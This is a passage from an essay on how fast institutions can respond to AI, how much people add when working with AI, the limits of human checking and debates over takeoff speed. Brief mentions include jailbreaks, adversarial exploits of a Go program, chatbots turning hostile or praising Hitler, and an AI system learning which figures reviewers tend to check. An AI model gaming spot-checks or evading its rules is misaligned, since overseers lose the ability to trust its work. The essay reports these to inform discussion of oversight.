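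Members of an organisation also have their own positions to protect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. A single panel might well act sooner, but some of the people who would have to approve it would lose influence.

Some of the delay is useful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier. Several of President Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes at first, and the extra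 days gave them time to consider a naval blockade. The paper argues that AI could speed up technology far more than it speeds up human discussions and official schedules.

### What has shortened the delay

Standing agencies save time because they have staff, legal powers and access to information before a crisis begins. Kelsey could stop thalidomide without a new law, and aviation regulators could ground an aircraft within days. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests concerned safety and outside testing, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can conduct its own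 evaluation of the model.

An agency can also become too dependent on the companies it supervises. Congressional investigators criticised the FAA for delegating much of the 737 MAX's safety approval to Boeing employees. AI regulators face a similar temptation, because companies have most of the expertise and computing power. An office with 36 evaluation staff can send dozens of letters in a month but can't examine that many advanced models.

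Emergency powers allow officials to act before completing the usual procedure. In 2020 the FDA authorised the first American COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the manufacturers applied, whereas a standard review takes about ten months. Congress had created the emergency route years earlier, and the FDA had worked with manufacturers on trial requirements well before the application. A new group of House of Representatives members interested in AI safety plans to assess incidents quickly. It can advise Congress but has no power to stop a company.

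The main danger of emergency powers is that officials use them on weak evidence or keep them too long. A time limit reduces both risks because officials must justify each extension. For AI, a short automatic pause after a serious incident would give investigators time without requiring them to know the cause first. The disruption would be manageable if most incidents proved harmless and the pauses stayed short.

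Rules can also include a procedure for updating them. Under the Montreal Protocol, member governments can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without every national parliament ratifying the change. In 1992 they used this power to move the deadline for ending CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission adjust the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to pose serious risks.

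The proposed AI Kill Switch Act shows why such adjustments matter. It would cover systems whose training costs more than $100 million in computing. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a company could match a $100 million system for about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two, even if computing power became no cheaper. The later systems could be just as dangerous but fall outside the law. Lowering the threshold each year would keep them covered, but it would also cover many harmless systems. A threshold based on what systems can do would avoid this problem if regulators had the people and tools to test each new model before the next one replaced it.

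## What people add when they work with AI

Regulators who lack the staff to test new models could use AI to help with the testing, and researchers already use it to write code and search the literature. If AI makes people better at their work, human problem-solving improves as AI does. But a person working with an AI system can do better than they would alone and still do worse than the system would alone, in which case their involvement adds nothing to the result.

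To find out whether people add anything, researchers need to measure people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Chess has the longest record of all three.

### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. The next year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer's help in a match in León, Spain, which ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier, when neither had a computer. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, so Kasparov's skill at calculation no longer gave him much of an advantage.

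Garry Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 "freestyle" tournament, held by the website Playchess, that allowed any combination of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a chess supercomputer that decisively beat one of the world's best grandmasters that year. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers and were good at deciding which positions the machines should examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

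The human contribution shrank as the programs improved. *Wired* reported that in a 2014 freestyle chess event, human-computer teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. We can conclude only that the teams were still competitive, because we don't know how many games each kind of entrant played.

Nobody has established exactly when people stopped helping, but chess ratings show why it had to happen. If one player's rating is d points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game is

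1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The best programs are now rated at least 700 points above the best humans, although programs and humans are rated on separate lists that are only roughly comparable. With a 700-point gap, the human would score less than two points in a hundred games. A player that much weaker can rarely tell when the program has chosen a bad move.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use chess programs, gives similar evidence. Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. The players may no longer add anything to their programs, or good play by both sides may always lead to a draw, in which case no one could add anything.

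### What Go players learned

In the board game Go, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined whether other professionals then learned from such programs. They took 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, a stronger program called KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the move it would have chosen itself:

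quality of a move = 100% − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gave a 52 percent chance of winning and the professional's gave 49 percent, the quality was 97 percent.

The quality of Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points. Since new moves were still no better than familiar ones, it is doubtful that novelty itself caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues leave that question open.

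The players did more than memorise the program's moves. About 40 percent of moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, even though by then 99 percent of games had followed a sequence that nobody had recorded before. Over the 30 moves each player makes in the part of the game the study covered, an improvement of 0.60 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points in the chance of beating an opponent who has not improved.

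The programs improved even more. In 2017 a new version of AlphaGo won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he began each game with two extra stones on the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts that advantage at about 18 points, which gave him an estimated 99 percent chance of winning at the start. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

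Before the match, Shin said nobody could currently beat AI in an even game (International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). A commentator quoted by The Korea Times thought that without ten years of training with AI, a human might have lost even with three extra stones.

People can learn general principles from a program, but they can't match its speed. KataGo can reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. Shin's tactics took this into account. In the second game, he used a long opening sequence that AlphaGo had made popular and settled a quarter of the board within 53 moves, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. That left KataGo less room to create complications.

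Very strong programs can also have blind spots. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding one of its groups while distracting it elsewhere on the board. He played without a computer's help, but he had learned the tactic from researchers who had trained another program to find weaknesses. People who know where a system fails can beat it even if they are much weaker players overall.

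### Trials outside games

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as diagnosing disease and detecting fake reviews. They expressed the differences in SDs, using a measure called Hedges' g:

| Comparison | Average difference (SD) |
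|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them would have done alone. Creative tasks showed a gain, but it could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results concerned such tasks. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference.

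One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If q is how often people choose the right answer when only one partner has it, then

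joint accuracy = share both get right + q × share only one gets right

These estimates assume that people and AI make their mistakes independently. For the hotel reviews, both were right in 40 percent of cases and exactly one was right in 48 percent. The joint accuracy of 69 percent therefore means that people chose the right answer in about 60 percent of disagreements. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 69 percent of those disagreements. For the birds, people chose correctly in about 86 percent of disagreements, compared with 61 percent if they had always trusted themselves.

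These experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026. As AI improves, it becomes the better partner on more tasks, and on those tasks people make the result worse. A later trial fits this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 typically scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

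People and AI may do better by dividing up the work in advance than by both answering the same question. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI software sorted the X-rays by risk. One radiologist read each low-risk image and two read each high-risk one, instead of two reading every image. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading. The trial did not test the software alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added.

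A company may also care more about whether AI can replace a colleague. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, and found that individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. This experiment also did not test AI alone, which is an increasingly important comparison.

### Checking as the limit

If AI produces the work and a person checks it, the time spent checking limits the gain. Suppose that a task takes someone h hours to do and v hours to check, that a share a of the AI's work passes, and that the person redoes the rest. The average time per task is

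v + (1 − a) × h

If a task takes ten hours to do by hand and two hours to check, and 80 percent of the AI's attempts pass, the person spends an average of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 hours per task and works two and a half times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the gain can't exceed the time to do the task divided by the time to check it (h/v), or fivefold in this example, however fast or capable the AI becomes. To gain more, people have to check faster or stop checking everything.

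When v is close to h, AI can slow people down. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on open-source projects they knew well. They expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it, partly because they had to review and correct its output. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with current AI. But it shows that people can badly misjudge how much time they spend checking.

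### More code than people can review

The best evidence on checking comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

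Not all of this came from AI. After removing changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.46 times. Developers gained about 12 percent when they first adopted AI and more as they used it longer. In the company's older code, the gain was small and statistically uncertain. Two methods that compared each new user only with colleagues who had not yet started gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, but they probably understate an effect that grows over time.

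Review changed much more than the output figures suggest:

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The number of pull requests that received a human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer carefully examined about as many changes as before. The number of changes without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

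So far this has not obviously lowered quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. He and colleagues note that these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, but the company can't know this yet, because the people who would have noticed slow damage are reading a smaller share of the code.

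Much AI-assisted code elsewhere also goes unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30 percent of those from people who run fleets of AI agents. Part of this gap comes from differences between the people, because those who run fleets had only about half of their changes reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI in open-source projects received no explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than its core members did.

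The gains from AI also get smaller between writing code and people using the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools. Developers who used every generation of tool recorded 180 percent more changes to code but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

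Their explanation is that AI's output and human effort are complements, meaning that one is of little use without the other. A standard production formula makes this precise. Let X be the AI's input and H the human input, with both equal to 1 at the start and equally important:

output = (½ × X^r + ½ × H^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which gives r = −3. If people contribute the same amount as before, doubling the AI's input raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited AI input raises it by only 26 percent (a factor of the cube root of 2). The equal weights are only for illustration, and real software passes through several such stages.

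The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output, since one release can contain far more than it used to. New apps may also have few users because people take time to discover them. Still, the two studies are consistent. The company in the first study got its extra code into use by letting AI do much of the reviewing, and the limit in the formula rises if AI takes over part of H. This leaves open who checks the AI reviewers.

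### Mathematics when a computer checks the proof

Mathematics has the best way so far to check AI's work, because a computer can check a proof without relying on another AI's judgment. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, the program that had let volunteers in the Equational Theories Project trust strangers' work. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

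Checking a proof by hand can take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that the way grocers stack oranges wastes the least space. After four years, the referees said they were 99 percent certain that it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales and a team then spent more than a decade rewriting the proof so that a computer could verify it, and finished in 2014. A specialist who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about 15 years to read them all. Lean can check a completed formal proof in minutes or hours.

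A successful check establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions in the file. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, which is easy to get wrong. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient, but a statement that overlooks them can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Reading a one-page statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading a hundred-page proof, so Lean greatly reduces the human work but doesn't eliminate it.

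Lean also cannot establish whether a result is new or worth knowing. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, which was useful but very different from solving open problems.

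Few fields can copy this arrangement. Software developers can prove that a small program meets a formal specification, but nobody has fully specified what makes a hospital good or a tax fair. A new drug still needs a trial in patients, however carefully AI has reasoned about it.

### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on AI may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before their centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

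The doctors may have come to depend on the highlighting, but the study could not rule out other causes. The centres did not assign patients at random, and they performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or seen healthier patients. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent. If AI improves detection, as most randomised trials have found, something besides lost skill probably changed.

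Experiments on learning are easier to interpret. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower than them on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm. In an Anthropic study from January 2026, Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it, and did not finish significantly faster.

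Both experiments tested people soon after they had learned something new. They show that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, but provide little evidence about whether experts lose skills over several years. Failure to acquire skills could be the larger problem for checking AI's work. Senior programmers learned to judge code partly by writing it, and companies now give much of that writing to AI.

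Go shows that a better outcome is possible. Professional players study with AI but have to play without it in tournaments, so they keep practising their own judgment and have good reason to understand what the program shows them. Most employers don't share tournament organisers' reason for making people work without AI. A hospital could ask doctors to do some examinations unaided, but patients might object if doctors find fewer growths that way.

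### Is intelligence social?

Comparing individuals with AI may miss something if most intelligence comes from how people work together. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy his accounts helped to run. Evans et al. expect the next leap likewise to come from billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents in shifting groups.

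They also see social reasoning inside individual models. In their earlier research, models trained only to give correct answers began to reason as a conversation between different viewpoints that questioned one another. Strengthening this pattern improved accuracy. They therefore recommend designing institutions for AI agents with defined roles, much as a court works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury do. AI systems with different purposes would check one another. For example, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination.

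The network scientist Petter Holme is unconvinced. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly blog post about the essay, he points out that groups can also make their members more foolish. He suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now roughly cancel out, so that neither people nor AI agents would get much further. He also distrusts analogies between AI agents and human society, since companies may develop agents in ways that have little to do with how people behave. Finally, he warns against relying on predictions from people with a stake in them, and all three of the essay's authors have positions at Google.

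Holme's point about analogies is strong. Human institutions work partly because people have different experiences and suffer if they fail, whereas a thousand copies of one model share the same training and may fail together. His claim that science shows collective intelligence doesn't scale is weaker, because science as a whole still makes progress even though productivity per researcher has fallen.

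The essay's account of history fits the evidence that population size, contact and tools explain most of what societies gained over the last ten thousand years. But it does not show that people will remain important members of the new groups, and its authors expect most of the minds in them to be non-biological. If intelligence comes from social organisation, a well-organised society of AI agents could have it too, and people would slow such a society down wherever it had to wait for them.

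### When people still add something

People can improve the result when they know something that the system doesn't. A nurse may know that a patient has stopped taking his pills, and a local engineer may remember that a bridge flooded in a year with no records. The difficulty is deferring to the system when they have no such knowledge. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person working alone would get 70. In five of the AI's ten errors, the person has information that lets her correct it, which raises the total to 95. If she also uses her own judgment instead of the AI's in 20 of the other cases, she will get about 14 of them right, where the AI would have got about 19, and the total falls back to 90.

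People can add information that an AI system lacks, but this contribution tends to shrink because someone can give the system that information next time. It lasts longest where circumstances keep changing or where people have good reason to keep information private.

People can contribute even when AI is much better at the work, if the results are easy to check. A manager who can't write a timetable for 300 trains can still use a simple program to confirm that no two trains need the same track at once. People can often make checking easier by changing what they ask for. A company could accept code only with tests that its own staff had chosen, and a ministry could require a source for every figure in a report and check a random sample. If 5 percent of the figures were wrong, a sample of 60 would include at least one error about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works well for ordinary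 mistakes but badly for a single disastrous error or for a system that has learned which figures people tend to check.

People also contribute by deciding what the work is for. An AI system may predict more accurately than any doctor how long a patient will live with and without surgery, but the patient decides whether an extra year is worth three months in hospital. Accuracy scores can't measure that contribution, because the right choice depends on what the patient wants. A city council makes the same kind of decision when it chooses between cheaper housing and a park. But the council decides little if the AI chooses which options to present and the councillors approve one without comment, as reviewers at the software company did with about half of all pull requests.

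## When slower AI progress helps people keep up

People need time to find out where an AI system fails, how to check its work and which decisions they should keep for themselves. The slower AI improves, the more of this they can do before a stronger system arrives. But extra time only helps if people learn from it and become more capable themselves, and neither happens automatically.

### What people can do with more time

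In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that a takeoff lasting decades would leave time to try different approaches one after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. He also expects better solutions to appear along the way and make most earlier preparations obsolete. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. This is plausible because researchers should learn more about future systems from a year of working with a nearly human-level one than from a year of guessing what it will be like.

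People have already learned useful things from small failures. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives two examples. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to chat for more than a few turns. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. In May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and largely recovered within the hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and five weeks later regulators approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares. Both failures were obvious and did limited harm, and the next systems were similar enough for the fixes to work.

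A faster takeoff would leave less time for such repairs. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Developers can now fix a jailbreak in the next version, but if AI improved dramatically within days, they might have to prevent every jailbreak before release. The chapter also predicts that a slow takeoff would give lagging companies time to catch up. No single company would then have all the power, though regulators would have more companies to watch.

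Christiano's slow takeoff leaves much less time than Bostrom's. CeSIA describes it as an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster than the original. If the original took about 80 years, this one would take between ten months and eight years. Christiano expects weaker AI to change the world considerably before the most powerful systems arrive, so governments would at least have some experience with AI by then. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

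### Small steps attract less scrutiny

A sudden danger can be easier to take seriously than a gradual one. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculations before testing one in 1945. Before CERN switched on its largest particle accelerator in 2008, physicists examined fears that it would create dangerous black holes and found no basis for them. Both projects had an obvious last moment to stop. AI that improves a little every month has no such moment, and each new version can seem safe because it looks much like the previous one, which did no harm.

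In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can go wrong. After several flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster rockets. Because the shuttles had returned safely, NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a ring failed and seven astronauts died.

Small risks also add up. Suppose a company makes 50 upgrades, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

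1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = about 40 percent

Small steps are safer than one large step only if people learn from them. A board that would never accept a 40 percent risk might approve all 50 upgrades without much discussion. But if the company learned enough from each upgrade to make the next one 10 percent less risky, the total risk would fall to about 9 percent.

People can also set thresholds where the technology doesn't provide any. A regulator could require an outside review whenever a model can handle tasks twice as long as the last reviewed model could. Comparing each model only with the one before it would miss small gains that add up to a large one.

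### A simple model of the gap

Suppose that AI creates a load of problems, P, that grows at a continuous rate a, while society's capacity to handle them, H, grows at rate h. After t years,

P/H = (P/H today) × e^((a − h) × t)

The ratio doubles every ln 2 / (a − h) years. The two quantities have no common scale, so the model can show how the rates interact but can't predict when trouble will come. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a similar gap between what AI can do and what people can control, and acknowledge the same problem.

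The table assumes that capacity grows by 2 percent a year without help from AI, roughly the rate at which productivity rises:

| | Load grows 20% a year | Load grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the ratio to double | about 4 years | about 35 years |
| The same, if AI also adds half its own growth rate to h | about 9 years | never, because the ratio stays constant |
| Time for the load to reach a ceiling on capacity of 100 times today's load | about 23 years | about 115 years |

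In the first row, slower growth postpones the problem and also leaves people with more capacity to handle it. By the time the load has grown tenfold, capacity has grown by a factor of 1.26 in the fast case and 3.2 in the slow one.

This advantage depends on improvements that take time however fast AI progresses, such as training specialists or reforming a ministry. If all growth in capacity came from AI, and capacity grew at half the rate of the load, it would grow by a factor of 3.2 for every tenfold rise in the load, whether AI progress was fast or slow. Slower progress would then only delay the widening gap between load and capacity.

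The second row adds help from AI to the 2 percent. If AI adds a share f of the load's growth rate to h, people keep up as long as

a ≤ 2% / (1 − f)

The limit is 4 percent a year when f is 50 percent and 20 percent a year when f is 90 percent. At the higher limit, people could keep up even in the fast case. But for f to reach 90 percent, AI would have to take over much of the checking, and people would have to trust AI whose work they might not be able to verify.

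Some parts of human capacity have a ceiling. People have only so many hours a day to read, and a legislature can debate only so many laws. The time in the last row is ln 100 / a, which doesn't depend on h, so faster growth in human capacity can't delay the date when the load reaches the ceiling. Raising the ceiling tenfold would delay that date by 12 years in the fast case and 58 in the slow one.

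The starting position also matters. Without help from AI, a society that could handle four times its present load would have about eight years before the load exceeded its capacity in the fast case, and 69 years in the slow one. If the load already exceeds capacity and the ratio between them stays constant, the society never catches up. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a widening gap nor a stable one proves whether safeguards are adequate.

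At 4 percent a year, people could therefore keep up, fall slowly behind or eventually run out of capacity, depending on how much AI helps them and whether their capacity has a ceiling. Even 20 percent is slow by the standards of late 2026. A load growing at 20 percent a year doubles about every 42 months, whereas METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months. Even at the slow pace considered earlier, the time horizon would double every 33 months. But problems need not grow as fast as the length of the tasks AI can do, especially if people are slow to use the systems that can do them.

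### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on this difference between what AI can do and how widely people use it. They distinguish between stages of progress, from new methods, such as language models, to products that use them, to the adoption of those products. Narayanan gives an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website. Language models made AI code editors possible, early adopters use the editors to build simple apps, and software made for each user might eventually follow. A breakthrough can speed up the first stage without speeding up the later ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades.

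Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 kinds of software that predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. The company Epic found it accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

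Other delays come from having to reorganise work. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years. Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which also changed how they hired and trained people.

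Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying and controlling what AI does. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, except in areas such as chess where speed is decisive. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections.

Evidence on human-AI teams suggests that the exceptions go well beyond chess. Even without time pressure, GPT-4 alone diagnosed difficult cases better than doctors who could consult it. Their account is more convincing about how fast society has to adapt to AI than about whether people can match it.

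The thesis is also hard to test. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to adopt their view, because the view doesn't depend on how good a particular model is. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it, so evidence has to come from what people do with the models.

### Bottlenecks and horses

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI but also expects slow change. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that the slowest parts of the economy tend to become a larger share of it. Suppose AI cuts costs by 90 percent in half the economy, and people keep buying everything in the same proportions. The old basket of goods then costs 55 instead of 100, so incomes buy about 1.8 times as much. The unimproved half, which might include schools and government offices, now takes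 91 percent of spending, so further gains in the other half make little difference.

People also become the bottleneck in joint work. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for medicines, the speed of drug approval limits how many reach patients. Cowen cites Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one poor performer lowers the value of everyone else's work. Suppose a product needs ten steps to go right, and a person doing one of them succeeds 80 percent of the time. If AI raises the success rate of each of the other nine from 95 to 99.9 percent, the chance that everything works rises from 50 to 79 percent. No further improvement in the AI can raise it above 80 percent.

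This argument holds only while a person still does that step. An employer who sees that the human step causes most of the failures has a strong reason to automate it, if the law allows it and the AI is good enough. The O-ring model therefore implies that AI may disappoint at first and that companies might later remove people from the process.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which he thinks would make the world very different after a few decades. But after 30 years, that would make the economy only about 16 percent larger than it would be otherwise. He also notes that North American growth has rarely been far from 2 percent a year. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a sudden jump, though people did nearly all the thinking for most of that period.

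Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, reaches a similar conclusion from older technologies. The first practical steam engine, built in 1712, pumped water, and James Watt didn't patent one that could turn machinery until 1781. Crawford compares today's AI to those early engines, useful for some jobs but unsuitable for others until the technology improves. When a reader objected that information now spreads within hours, Crawford agreed that this would speed up the transition but still expected it to take decades.

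Crawford's best example is the effect of railways on horses. Railways carried goods over long distances but not to the farm or the shop, so demand for horses rose. The 1860 American census noted the increase. The number of horses and mules reached about 26 million around 1915. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the remaining work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. New technology can increase demand for workers for decades before another technology replaces them.

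### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones. It cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update. Its owner took it down briefly, but millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned.

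Such surveys measure how many people have tried AI, not how much they rely on it. The AI Futures Project argues that time spent using AI is also a poor measure, since an official could get a trade policy from a chatbot in one session. That is true of a few powerful users, but a hospital changes how it works only when most of its staff change their daily work.

The AI Futures Project's claim that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever is weaker. When a reader questioned it, the group acknowledged that its chart covers only about the last 20 years. The chart therefore compares ChatGPT mostly with other digital products, which people could also start using without buying new equipment.

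The reply's main point is that the early adopters who matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company doesn't have to persuade a hospital board or rebuild a factory before it uses a new model in its own research. If using the model this way speeds up development of the next one, slow adoption elsewhere won't slow AI progress.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how much data today's AI needs. One reader objected that teenagers may have an inborn advantage. The group answered that teenagers probably build on what they already know about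 the world, and that future AI could do the same.

Slow progress is also a poor reason to delay preparing, as the AI Futures Project argues with examples such as antibiotic resistance. People noticed that danger decades ago, and limiting antibiotic use early would have been much cheaper than finding new drugs now.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of when a takeoff ends. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say it could end when AI far exceeds people in almost every area, or when AI does almost all productive work. AI could reach the first point long before the second if people were slow to hand over their work.

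### What adoption looks like in 2026

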